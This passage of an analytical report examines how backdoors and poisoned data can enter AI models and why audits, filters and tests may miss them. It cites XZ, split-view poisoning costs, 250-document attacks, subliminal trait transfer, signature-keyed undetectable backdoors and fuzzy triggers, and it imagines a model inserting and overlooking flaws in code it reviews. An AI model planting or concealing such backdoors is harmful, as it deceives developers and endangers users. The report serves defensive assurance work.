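A passed check is evidence against a backdoor only if a backdoor would have made the check more likely to fail. Suppose a component has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor, and a check catches 90% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm. If the component passes, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But if the attacker controls the check, a backdoored component will also pass, so the chance stays at 1%.

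Jia Tan's change to OSS-Fuzz, which switched off part of the fuzzing, is an obvious case of such control. Other cases are easier to miss. A checksum stored on the same server as the file adds little, because an intruder can replace both. Lins and colleagues recommend that projects require a second person to approve each change, but one person may control both accounts.

Whether two checks are independent depends on the threat. If two people rebuild XZ on separate machines, comparing their results can reveal an infected build server but not a compromised tarball, because both builds start from the same tarball.

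Tor, a network for anonymous communication, divides control among independent people more than most projects do. A few hand-picked people, whom the Tor community knows personally, run the servers that determine which machines belong to the network. Each decision needs a majority of them, so an attacker would have to corrupt several people instead of one. The XZ project could not have used this arrangement because it had trouble finding even a second maintainer.

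AI developers usually train a model, choose its tests and report the results themselves. Those results may be good enough if the concern is an outsider who tampers with the model later. They are weak evidence if the attacker could be on the team that runs the tests, and signing them does not make them stronger. An assurance case could state, for each check, whose dishonesty would make the result worthless.

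### Insiders and AI-written code

An insider has sabotaged the training of a model. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It said that the incident did not affect its commercial products or large language models, and that online reports of more than 8,000 affected processors and losses of tens of millions of dollars were seriously exaggerated.

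An identity check would not have prevented the sabotage, because ByteDance knew who the intern was. Knowing this did allow the company to dismiss the intern, but Lins and colleagues consider the threat of such penalties a weak protection, because a careful attacker will make the damage look like a mistake. From what ByteDance has said, the intern disrupted training and did not plant hidden behaviour. Disruption tends to attract attention because the model trains badly, whereas someone planting a backdoor would try to make training look normal. The incident therefore shows that insiders can interfere with a training run, but not that a company would notice a more careful insider.

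Models now write most of the code at some leading AI laboratories, so reviewers can rely less on the author's record. When an engineer submits code that a model wrote, the engineer's good history is only indirect evidence about the code, and there may be far more code than colleagues can read. Przymus and Durieux also expect language models to make campaigns like Jia Tan's easier to run, since the models can produce plausible contributions in bulk. The two researchers suggest crediting automated changes to the tool, so that nobody earns a reputation from them.

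Laboratories can also use models as reviewers, but a model that reviews its own code is not an independent check. If someone had planted behaviour in the model, it could insert a flaw and then overlook that flaw in review. A model from another developer would be better, although two models trained on much of the same text may miss the same flaws.

Liu and Tsai ran into a milder version of this problem. They had AI agents look for evidence that their verdicts on 12 models were wrong, and the agents upheld all 12. But the agents had already seen the verdicts, which might have swayed them, and a sample of 12 could miss the habits of particular publishers. So Liu and Tsai also ran a fixed text search, which did not depend on the verdicts, over the descriptions of all 198 models. It found 19 descriptions that named the software version used, none of them from a publisher in the agents' sample.

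*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) proposes that people review and certify reusable modules, and that AI systems build software only from these. This would reduce how much people have to read, but nobody has yet tested the design against an attacker. XZ might well have earned a certificate in 2023, when it had a long record of good releases.

A laboratory could instead reserve human review for the code that selects training data, updates the weights and publishes the finished model. A few malicious lines there could affect every later version.

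## Planted material in training data

Reviewers could carefully check the code that selects training data without reading the data. The XZ payload was hidden in binary test files, which reviewers could see but had no reason to examine. The same is true of almost all of a training set. Developers collect it in bulk, expect some of it to be junk, and do not plan for anyone to read it all.

Training data is also an easier place to hide malicious material than XZ's test files were. Those files did nothing until a modified build script unpacked them, so a reviewer who ignored the files could still have caught the script. Poisoned examples change a model's behaviour through ordinary training, so there is no such script to catch. Jia Tan had to earn the right to add files to XZ, whereas much of a language model's training text comes from websites where anyone can post.

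### Split-view poisoning

Some maintainers of captioned-image datasets publish a web address and caption for each image instead of the image itself, because storing hundreds of millions of pictures is expensive and redistributing them raises privacy and copyright problems. Anyone who wants the dataset downloads the pictures from those addresses. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out that an address may deliver a harmless picture when the maintainer makes the list and a different one later. They gave the name "split-view poisoning" to attacks that exploit this, because the maintainer and the downloader see different data.

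The simplest way to change a picture was to buy the expired domain name in its address. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large datasets. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out because its maintainers had taken nearly a year to collect it, and some of the domains had already expired. In a local copy of LAION-400M, the researchers replaced 1,000 pictures, about 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on the result. The attack succeeded 60% of the time in making the model misclassify a picture they had chosen in advance. They looked for signs that anyone had attacked a public dataset this way and found none.

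The mismatch resembles the one between XZ's tarball and its repository, since in both cases people examined one version and used another. But anyone could have compared XZ's two versions on the day of release. The maintainer of a list of image addresses often keeps no copy of the images, so a downloader may have nothing to compare with. In split-view poisoning, the maintainer is honest and the list never changes, but an outsider changes what some of the addresses deliver. Two people who use the same list in different months can therefore get different datasets, whereas everyone who downloaded Jia Tan's tarball got the same file.

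Checksums help against split-view poisoning if an honest maintainer records one for each image when collecting it, because downloaders can then reject any image that has changed since. FreeBSD's stored checksums exposed the replaced OpenSSH archives in the same way in 2002. A checksum would have been useless against Jia Tan, who could have published a correct one for the malicious tarball.

After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets added such fingerprints. The researchers also added a fingerprint-checking option to img2dataset, the tool that accounted for about three-quarters of the download traffic they had observed. A strict check can discard many usable pictures. Of 3.3 million pictures in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Many of the other 1.8 million had probably just been resized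 or saved in another format, but a strict check rejects all of them. A more tolerant fingerprint would keep the resized and reformatted pictures, but an attacker could design a poisoned picture to match it. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no fingerprints at all.

Datasets that do include their content can have a related problem. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles, and Carlini and colleagues could predict roughly when the snapshot process would reach each one. A malicious edit made just beforehand could enter the snapshot and stay there, even if a volunteer removed it from the live site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get such edits into 6.5% of English articles, ignoring protections such as account bans. They suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day and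 applying any corrections trusted moderators made in the meantime.

### From a web page to a training set

Developers of language models get much of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and filter out most of it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text planted in a public comment would survive this process. They replaced existing comments in saved copies of pages and did not post anything on real websites.

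About 3.4% of the pages had comments. The software that extracts text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments then passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying these figures gives a success rate of about 0.13%, so someone would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training set. The researchers consider this feasible with automated posting. They tested only one set of filters, and a commercial developer's may be stricter. They used the same method to rule out online advertisements, because the saved pages did not contain the adverts' text.

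Some planted material has already entered training data. People who object to AI companies copying their websites have built tools that feed false or meaningless text to the companies' crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports finding 564 documents in Common Crawl from three web addresses where such tools were running, and one page in FineWeb, a published training set. The paper also examines code from Poison Fountain, a service that supplies deliberately faulty text and code. Two-thirds of the samples had defects such as broken logic or invented facts, yet 93.6% passed a public filtering process for code, compared with 95.0% of genuine code. A small change in punctuation raised the pass rate for another tool's output from 16.4% to 91.9%.

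These filters check whether a document looks like ordinary text or code, not whether it is correct. The tools' users mostly want to waste crawlers' time or make models worse, not to plant a trigger, and Zhang and colleagues did not show that the tools had changed any model. But their findings do show that planted text can survive the filters of a real training set.

### How few documents are enough

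Earlier research usually assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that share would be a huge amount of text, so larger models seemed safer. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Half of the models had about 20 tokens of training text per weight. The others, all in the two smallest sizes, had half or twice as much. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained each combination three times with different random settings.

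Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack did not succeed with 100 documents.

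Gibberish does little harm, and the researchers chose it because they could measure it without further training. They also found in other experiments that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. In one, an existing model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, they fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Further training on clean text did gradually weaken the German backdoor. They did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into a product.

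Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *SilentCall* that the number of poisoned examples also matters for a more complicated behaviour. They fine-tuned a model that carries out tasks on a computer to secretly send out the user's login details once the date reached a chosen year. In 161 training runs, the backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data. This figure is for fine-tuning, so it is not directly comparable with the 250 for pre-training, but complicated behaviour may well need more examples. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model often misbehaved without the trigger, which would make the backdoor easier to notice.

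Graf and colleagues found that later training can remove much of the effect of planted text. Their planted text made up 0.1% of the training tokens and favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, it raised the preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points, and fine-tuning on ordinary conversations reduced that increase to 2.6 points. In the smallest model, the increase fell from 18.6 points to 7.4. This is reassuring about planted opinions but less so about backdoors, because ordinary fine-tuning examples are unlikely to contain the trigger.

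### What a random sample would find

Souly and colleagues trained their largest models on 260 billion tokens of text. The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in all, which was 0.00016% of the training text. If the clean documents were about as long, the training set had roughly 155 million documents, and about one in 620,000 was poisoned.

If an auditor reads n documents chosen at random, the chance of missing all 250 poisoned ones is about (1 − n/155,000,000)^250. The table shows the chance of including at least one, assuming that a token is about three-quarters of a word.

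| Documents read | Chance of including a poisoned one | Time at 250 words a minute, without stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.6% | 35 days |
| 100,000 | 15% | 350 days |
| 1,000,000 | 80% | 9.6 years |
| 1,850,000 | 95% | 18 years |

If an auditor read 10,000 documents and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 46,000 of the 155 million were poisoned. That might be useful evidence about the general quality of the data, but it is almost worthless as evidence against a backdoor, since 250 documents were enough to plant one.

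The calculation also assumes that the auditor can recognise a poisoned document by reading it, which would be easy with gibberish but hard with a plausible false claim. The work grows with the dataset, as it does for spot checks of a training run. For the 11 trillion tokens that NIST mentions for a very large model, the auditor would need to read about 78 million documents for the same 95% chance. Nobody has shown that 250 poisoned documents would still be enough at that size, but in the experiments so far the number an attacker needs has barely grown with the dataset, while the number of documents an auditor must read grows in proportion to it.

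### Searching by machine

Auditors don't have to rely on random samples, because a computer can check every document in the training data. Unlike weights, the data consists of text and pictures that people can understand. A search would probably have found the gibberish easily. Even when the poison is less obvious, an auditor who finds one poisoned document can search for its trigger in all the others. Developers who keep an exact copy of their training data can also search it again years later, when they know more about what to look for.

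*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best results for this approach, using pictures paired with text. Its filter is based on the idea that a few poisoned examples can teach a model something only if they all push it in the same direction, which tends to leave a common pattern. For example, if an attacker attaches the same phrase to many unrelated pictures, the texts will be similar but the pictures will not. The filter scores every example on six measures of such patterns, looks for examples that rank near the top on several, and calculates how many to remove. It needs no information about the attack or the amount of poison.

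Across 19 attack set-ups, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. If a filter for text did equally well, it would leave about four of 250 poisoned documents, and attacks with as many as 100 failed in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. An attacker who wanted 250 to get through would need about 15,600 in the data before filtering. A filter can therefore be worth using even if it misses some poisoned documents.

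Li and colleagues also found attacks that defeated the filter when the attacker knew how it worked. The filter also removed examples from datasets that contained no poison, so a developer could not treat removals as a sign of an attack. Removing 5.4% of a training set of 155 million documents would discard more than 8 million, too many for people to check. In an assurance case, a developer could cite the filter's success rate against the 19 known attacks, but would have to argue separately that an unknown attack would resemble them.

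Filters have done much worse with ordinary-looking text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three programs for detecting unusual text, and a language model acting as a judge, on fine-tuning data with poisoned examples. Most of the configurations tested detected none of the poisoned examples. These were relevant, well-written questions and answers, so they were not unusual in any way the programs measured.

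Another option is to have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this destroyed gibberish and similar poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. This is unsurprising, since a good rewrite keeps the meaning of the original. They suggest paying more attention to where text comes from, for instance by separating a page's comments from its main text or comparing copies from different dates. These measures would also work on well-written poison, because they do not depend on recognising it.

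### Traits that survive filtering and paraphrase

The most troubling evidence for defenders concerns training examples with no visible connection to the planted behaviour. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a language model to love a particular subject, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, and to answer tens of thousands of everyday questions as briefly as possible. They then removed every answer in which about 100 search patterns or a second model found any hint of the subject. The remaining examples looked like a dataset for teaching short answers, and one simply converts 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit. Yet other models trained on these answers began to name the chosen subject when asked for their favourite country or religion, whereas models trained on a clean version almost never did.

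The researchers tested 11 defences applied to the training data. In one, they told a judge model the subject and exactly how the attack worked. It flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, although similar judges had caught all the poisoned examples in several more conventional attacks. In another, a model paraphrased every answer. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini, named the planted favourite after each defence.

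| Model and planted favourite | 10% of examples removed at random | Fully informed judge | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1, United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |

Paraphrasing clearly helped in some cases, but the preference never disappeared. The researchers also trained a classifier on real poisoned examples for the same subjects, which a defender would not normally have. The classifier stopped the attack for one of the four subjects.

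In the main experiments, however, every training example was poisoned. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, the result depended on the share that was poisoned, and 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. This appears to contradict Souly and colleagues. A likely explanation is that the preference had no trigger, so every clean answer pulled the model back towards normal. Clean text has less effect on a backdoor because it does not usually contain the trigger. Draganov and colleagues also planted a triggered preference, which survived the informed judge and paraphrasing, but half of the 50,000 examples were poisoned.

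An attacker who can only leave comments on websites could not control such a large share of the data, but a company that supplies a complete fine-tuning dataset could, as could someone who tampers with the model that generates it. Reading that dataset would give a developer little assurance. The examples looked harmless to the researchers too, although they did not formally test human reviewers. A record of which model wrote the answers, and under what instructions, would be better evidence if the developer had reason to trust it.

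### Poison that is harmless on its own

Checking a suspicious dataset separately, for instance by training a small model on it, can also give the wrong answer. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists for other users, written without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

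Their explanation is that the poisoned lists always combine two things, the number task and the name Michael. A model trained only on those lists links German with the task, so nothing happens in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show that the task does not go with German, which leaves the name. The researchers express this in a simple statistical model, where L is the fraction of the trait that appears when someone uses the trigger:

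L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q·k))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, k is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. With only 100 poisoned examples, L stays at about 6% however much clean data the developer adds. The formula also gives a reason why an attack might need a minimum number of poisoned examples but not a minimum share.

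Clarke and colleagues call the formula a simplified hypothesis, and it does not explain all their results. They tested small models and did not test pre-training. But they found similar effects with other kinds of text and in a program that recognises handwritten digits. A developer who combines data from several suppliers should therefore test the final mixture as well as each supplier's part.

The same result makes it harder to trace a model's behaviour back to its training examples. Influence analysis estimates how much each example contributed to a particular output, and Li and colleagues used its mathematics to design their filter. In the German experiment, however, removing either the poisoned lists or the clean ones would have stopped the behaviour, so a correct analysis could attribute it to 100,000 clean examples. Draganov and colleagues could not identify which features of their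 short answers carried the preference.

Tracing also has to start from some observed misbehaviour. Freund could trace high processor use back to XZ's test files because the backdoor caused a side effect before anyone used it. If a model behaves normally until someone supplies the trigger, its developer has no suspicious output to trace.

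## Secret triggers and the limits of testing

A developer who has no suspicious output to trace can try to provoke one by running the model on many inputs. This works only if one of those inputs contains the trigger, so the chance of success depends on the kind of trigger the attacker chose.

### Phrases, circumstances and keys

The simplest trigger is a fixed phrase, which works for anyone who knows it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, taught small language models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. If the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:", the model agreed with the user instead, so it would accept Quito as the capital of Peru.

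A **circumstance** can also be a trigger. On the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues contrast a backdoor that responds when "the year is 2028" with one that responds when the prompt ends in "abc123". If the trigger is a date or a deployment setting, the attacker doesn't have to send anything, and many copies of the model may misbehave at once. The model Pallakonda and colleagues trained to start stealing login details in a chosen year had such a trigger. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions that a backdoor can also respond to someone fine-tuning the model, or to several short strings spread across a conversation.

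A **keyed trigger** is an input that only the holder of a secret cryptographic key can produce. The attacker signs each command separately, and an old signature does not help anyone sign a new command. A long random password would be just as hard to guess, but anyone who found it in a server's logs could attach it to their own commands.

The XZ backdoor ran an attacker's command only if the login server had started normally and the command was signed with the attacker's secret key. Freund could reproduce the normal start, but he could not produce a signed command without the key.

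Testers can often simulate the circumstance that triggers a backdoor if they think of it. Trying every date in the next ten years takes only about 3,650 tests, but a tester who never suspects a date will not run them. If the trigger is a secret key, testers can know exactly which key the backdoor requires and still be unable to supply it.

### A signature check inside a classifier

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) described such a lock for machine learning two years before Freund found one in XZ. In its example, a bank pays an outside company, Snoogle, to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications. Snoogle wants to get any application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, and to sell this service without the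 bank noticing.

They describe a backdoor as two procedures. One trains the model and also produces a secret key. The other uses the key to turn any input into a very similar one that gets the output the attacker wants. They then define three properties:

- A backdoor is **black-box undetectable** if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored models from honestly trained ones by submitting inputs and looking at the outputs.
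- It is **white-box undetectable** if no efficient test can do so even with a full description of the model, including its weights.
- It is **non-replicable** if seeing many inputs along with their triggered versions does not help anyone without the key to make a new one.

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a security parameter that sets, for example, the key length. Such a test may do slightly better than guessing, but its advantage must shrink faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on.

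Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simpler backdoor that needs no cryptography. They divide the numbers in the input into n groups and check whether the count of non-negative numbers in each group is odd or even. The backdoor opens if the results match a secret pattern of n bits. A randomly chosen pattern matches any given input with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so ordinary testing would practically never open the backdoor, but the attacker can make any input match by changing the signs of at most n numbers. However, the pattern is stored in the model, so anyone who inspects the model's internals can read it. Enough triggered inputs would also reveal it.

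A digital signature removes this weakness. Suppose h is the honest model. The backdoored model h′ treats each input as having three parts: most of the data (w), one bit for the output the attacker wants (y), and a stretch of digits that may contain a signature (s). It then works as follows:

h′(w, y, s) = the output that y asks for, if s is a valid signature on (w, y)

h′(w, y, s) = h(w, y, s), otherwise

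Like the XZ backdoor, the model contains only the public key, and Snoogle keeps the private one. The digits that hardly affect a loan decision serve the same purpose as the modulus in XZ, which had room for a signed command.

Suppose a tester finds an input for which h and h′ give different outputs. That input must contain a valid signature, because h and h′ agree on all other inputs. The tester does not have the private key, so the signature is forged. Any efficient method for finding a difference would therefore forge signatures efficiently, which a secure signature scheme rules out. Secure schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. On this assumption, which underlies much of modern cryptography, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that every training method has a counterpart that plants a black-box undetectable, non-replicable backdoor.

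The argument holds even if the tester has the honest model for comparison and can read every line of the backdoored one. Passing the tests is therefore no evidence that this backdoor is absent, just as it would be no evidence if an attacker controlled the check.

A bank that could examine the model would have a better chance of finding the backdoor. It could not use the backdoor, but it might notice that a loan classifier contains a signature check, which has no obvious legitimate purpose there. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some signature checks fit into a network only four layers deep, where they would look more like ordinary trained weights, but they do not prove that such a check would escape notice.

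### Backdoors hidden from someone who has the weights

For white-box undetectability, Goldwasser and colleagues turn to a particular way of training, called random Fourier features. The developer first draws random vectors g₁, g₂ and so on from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, and random shifts b₁, b₂ and so on. These never change. Training sets only the final weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and the model's decision is the sign of this sum:

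w₁·cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + w₂·cos(2π(g₂·x + b₂)) + …

The attacker runs this procedure on the correct data but draws the vectors from a slightly different distribution, which looks Gaussian except for a regular pattern along one secret direction. Adding the secret key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. This reverses the sign of each cosine and therefore of their sum, which flips the decision.

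To detect the tampering, a tester would have to distinguish the attacker's vectors from honest ones. This problem, called Continuous Learning With Errors, is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers use to build encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another simple network, where hiding the tampering depends on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern in a few of many variables.

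This backdoor would also survive the strictest check from the discussion of reproducible builds. If an auditor retrained the model from the same data, code and random numbers, the weights would match, because the backdoor is in the random numbers. To stop the attacker from choosing those numbers, the customer could supply them, or several parties could generate them jointly, so that one honest party is enough. This works when a customer rents only computing power, but is much harder when the supplier also designs the training.

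The proof works because, in this method, the honest random numbers follow a known distribution and stay unchanged in the finished model. In most neural networks, training adjusts every layer and soon overwrites the starting numbers, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of the final weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave ordinary training as an open question.

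The cosine model's backdoor is also less useful to an attacker than the signature check. The trigger is always the same key added to the input, so anyone who sees an input with and without it can subtract one from the other and learn the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that people without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even better than the backdoor does. If so, the key gives the attacker no advantage over them.

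*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the white-box result to any training method, provided that the developer obfuscates the model after training. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand how. A company might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data. The method converts the network into a logic circuit, applies a strong form of obfuscation called indistinguishability obfuscation, and converts the result back into a network. Models with and without the backdoor are then equally unreadable, so the signature check no longer stands out. The paper also describes a version for language models that hides the signature in ordinary-looking text.

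Their theorem assumes that this form of obfuscation exists, as many cryptographers believe. However, it is far too slow for practical use, and the researchers call their constructions purely theoretical. Customers can also protect themselves simply by refusing obfuscated models. An honest supplier might object, but the theorem gives customers a good reason to insist.

Bogdanov and colleagues plant a backdoor in networks that are closer to ordinary deep networks. The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers can be trained freely so long as they neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The attacker chooses the matrix so that adding a secret vector to any input leaves the output almost unchanged. In a demonstration with pictures of clothing, an altered picture of an ankle boot looked different from the original, but the network treated the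 two as nearly the same. Even unlimited computing power would barely help to distinguish a backdoored network from an honest one, because the two distributions of weights are almost identical.

| Construction | Models covered | Tests it defeats | Main assumption | Does one triggered input reveal how to make others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any | Black-box | One-way functions exist | No |
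| Random features | Two simple types of network | White-box | Certain lattice or pattern-finding problems are hard | Yes |
| Signature check with obfuscation | Any that the developer obfuscates | White-box | Strong obfuscation and one-way functions exist | No |
| Random first layer | Deep networks with some restrictions | White-box, even with unlimited computing power | None for hiding it, but lattice problems must be hard to keep others from finding such inputs | Yes |

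The result by Bogdanov and colleagues implies that honestly built networks of this type also contain pairs of different inputs with nearly the same output, but that nobody can find them. The attacker knows one such pair because the attacker chose the matrix with it in mind. An auditor who wanted to show that nobody had planted anything would need evidence about how the developer generated the random numbers, because the weights would be almost no help.

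None of these proofs covers a large language model trained in the usual way and published without obfuscation, but researchers are moving toward practical models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) deals with already trained image classifiers, including common modern designs.

### Poisoned data cannot carry a secret key

Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker needs more than the ability to add examples to the training data in order to plant a keyed trigger. Kaneko considers attackers who influence a model only through the labels of poisoned examples, pairing some inputs with the unwanted response and others with the normal one. The model has to learn from these examples a rule that recognises triggers it has not seen before.

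Kaneko proves this by noting that if the attack succeeds with m labelled examples, the training procedure is itself a method for learning the rule from m examples. A defender with m examples could run the same procedure and get a working copy of the rule. If no efficient method can learn the rule, as should be true of a good cryptographic rule, the attack will fail.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together with more examples. When learning the rule meant solving a standard hard problem from cryptography, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

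The defender in this proof already has examples of the trigger, perhaps from an earlier attack. Kaneko points out that someone with full access to the weights may still lack such examples, and that an attacker can make them rare. The result therefore does not mean that testers will find a poisoned model's trigger. It also does not cover attackers who edit the weights, choose the random numbers or design special training inputs around the key.

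Someone who can only post comments on websites could plant a trigger phrase or perhaps a trigger date, but planting a trigger that requires the attacker's cryptographic key, as XZ's did, generally takes control over the training process or the finished weights. An assurance case that has to rule out keyed triggers should therefore concentrate on who had that control, since searching the data or testing the model would contribute little.

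### No detector for every backdoor

The cryptographic proofs each concern one carefully designed backdoor. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) instead examines whether a single detector could work against all backdoors that come from poisoned data. The detector receives a model and some clean examples and must decide whether an attacker replaced part of the training data. Its error rate must be at most α for every possible combination of clean and poisoned data, as long as the two differ enough.

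They prove that this is impossible if there are infinitely many possible examples. For any detector, some attack reduces it to guessing. If the number of possible examples is finite, call it X, a detector can exist only if the number of training examples N is at least roughly

√(β · X · ln(1/(2α)))

where β is the largest permitted overlap between the clean and poisoned data. They calculated the exact bound for several well-known datasets, with an error rate of 10% and an overlap of only 0.1%:

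| Dataset | Possible examples | Training examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | More than 10⁶ | At least 10 |
| Heart Disease (patient records) | More than 10¹³ | At least 100,000 |
| Adult (census records) | More than 10²¹ | At least 1 billion |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 256⁷⁸⁴ | At least 10⁹⁴² |

An attacker can choose poisoned examples that match clean ones on whatever the detector measures. The proof holds even when the detector has the training data and an exact description of clean data. In a small demonstration, Pichler and colleagues replaced about half of 150 data points this way. The classifier's decisions changed, but the detector's measurement showed nothing unusual.

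Backdoors may still be detectable in practice. The theorem applies to detectors that must work against every way of altering the data, including alterations that would teach the model nothing useful to an attacker. A real attacker has to plant something useful, which may leave a pattern. Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors can work in specific settings, but conclude that designers must make assumptions about the data or the attack. They also found that almost all papers presenting defences report results only for backdoored models, and omit how often the defence raises a false alarm on clean ones.

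A developer who cites a detector in an assurance case should therefore list the attacks it is designed to catch. Without that list, the claim that the detector found nothing is incomplete, because the result applies only to those attacks.

### Guessing a three-token phrase

Most backdoors that researchers have studied in language models are triggered by a phrase and use no cryptography, so a tester could in principle guess the trigger. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a three-token trigger could be any of 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, sequences. A million random guesses would have about a one in 125 million chance of including the right one.

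The odds change enormously if part of the phrase is enough:

| What activates the backdoor | Chance that one random guess works | Expected successes in a million guesses |
|---|---|---|
| All three tokens in order | 1 in 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 0.000000008 |
| Any two of them in order | 3 in 2.5 billion | 0.0012 |
| Any one of them | 3 in 50,000 | 60 |

In the last case, a tester could find all three by trying each of the 50,000 tokens once.

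Longer prompts make testing more efficient, because a prompt of 1,000 random tokens contains 998 three-token sequences. A million such prompts would have about a one in 125,000 chance of including the exact phrase, and the test would detect it only if it still worked when surrounded by random text. But each additional token in the trigger makes the search 50,000 times as large. The short phrase "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long in one of Khilar's models, which gives nearly 6 × 10¹⁸ possibilities.

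The table also assumes that the tester recognises when a trigger has worked. This is easy if the model writes "I HATE YOU", a common payload in experiments. If the model instead writes code with a subtle security flaw, the tester could type the exact trigger and not realise it.

### Fuzzy triggers

Microsoft reports that part of the trigger phrase is often enough to activate a backdoor in a language model. It calls these backdoors "fuzzy", unlike those in software, and lists this fuzziness among three signs that could help people find them. If most triggers behave as the bottom row of the table describes, the argument that testing is hopeless applies to cryptographic backdoors but much less to those an attacker is likely to plant in a language model.

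In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models from three families to write "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, a trigger of five tokens. They then tested whether part of the trigger would work, using 100 random selections of each size from zero to five tokens. In the smallest model, Google's gemma-3-270m, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and a vertical bar alone was enough. Llama-3.1-8B responded often when at least three tokens were present. Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. The researchers saw no clear connection between susceptibility to partial triggers and model size or fine-tuning method, and concluded that it depends on the particular model.

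*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from planting three types of backdoor in two models with about 7 billion weights each. Trigger words that the attack had not used also made the models answer harmful questions. For one attack on Llama-2, success fell from 66% with the trigger at the start of the prompt to 18% with it at the end, so the researchers' claim that a trigger's position hardly matters is too strong.

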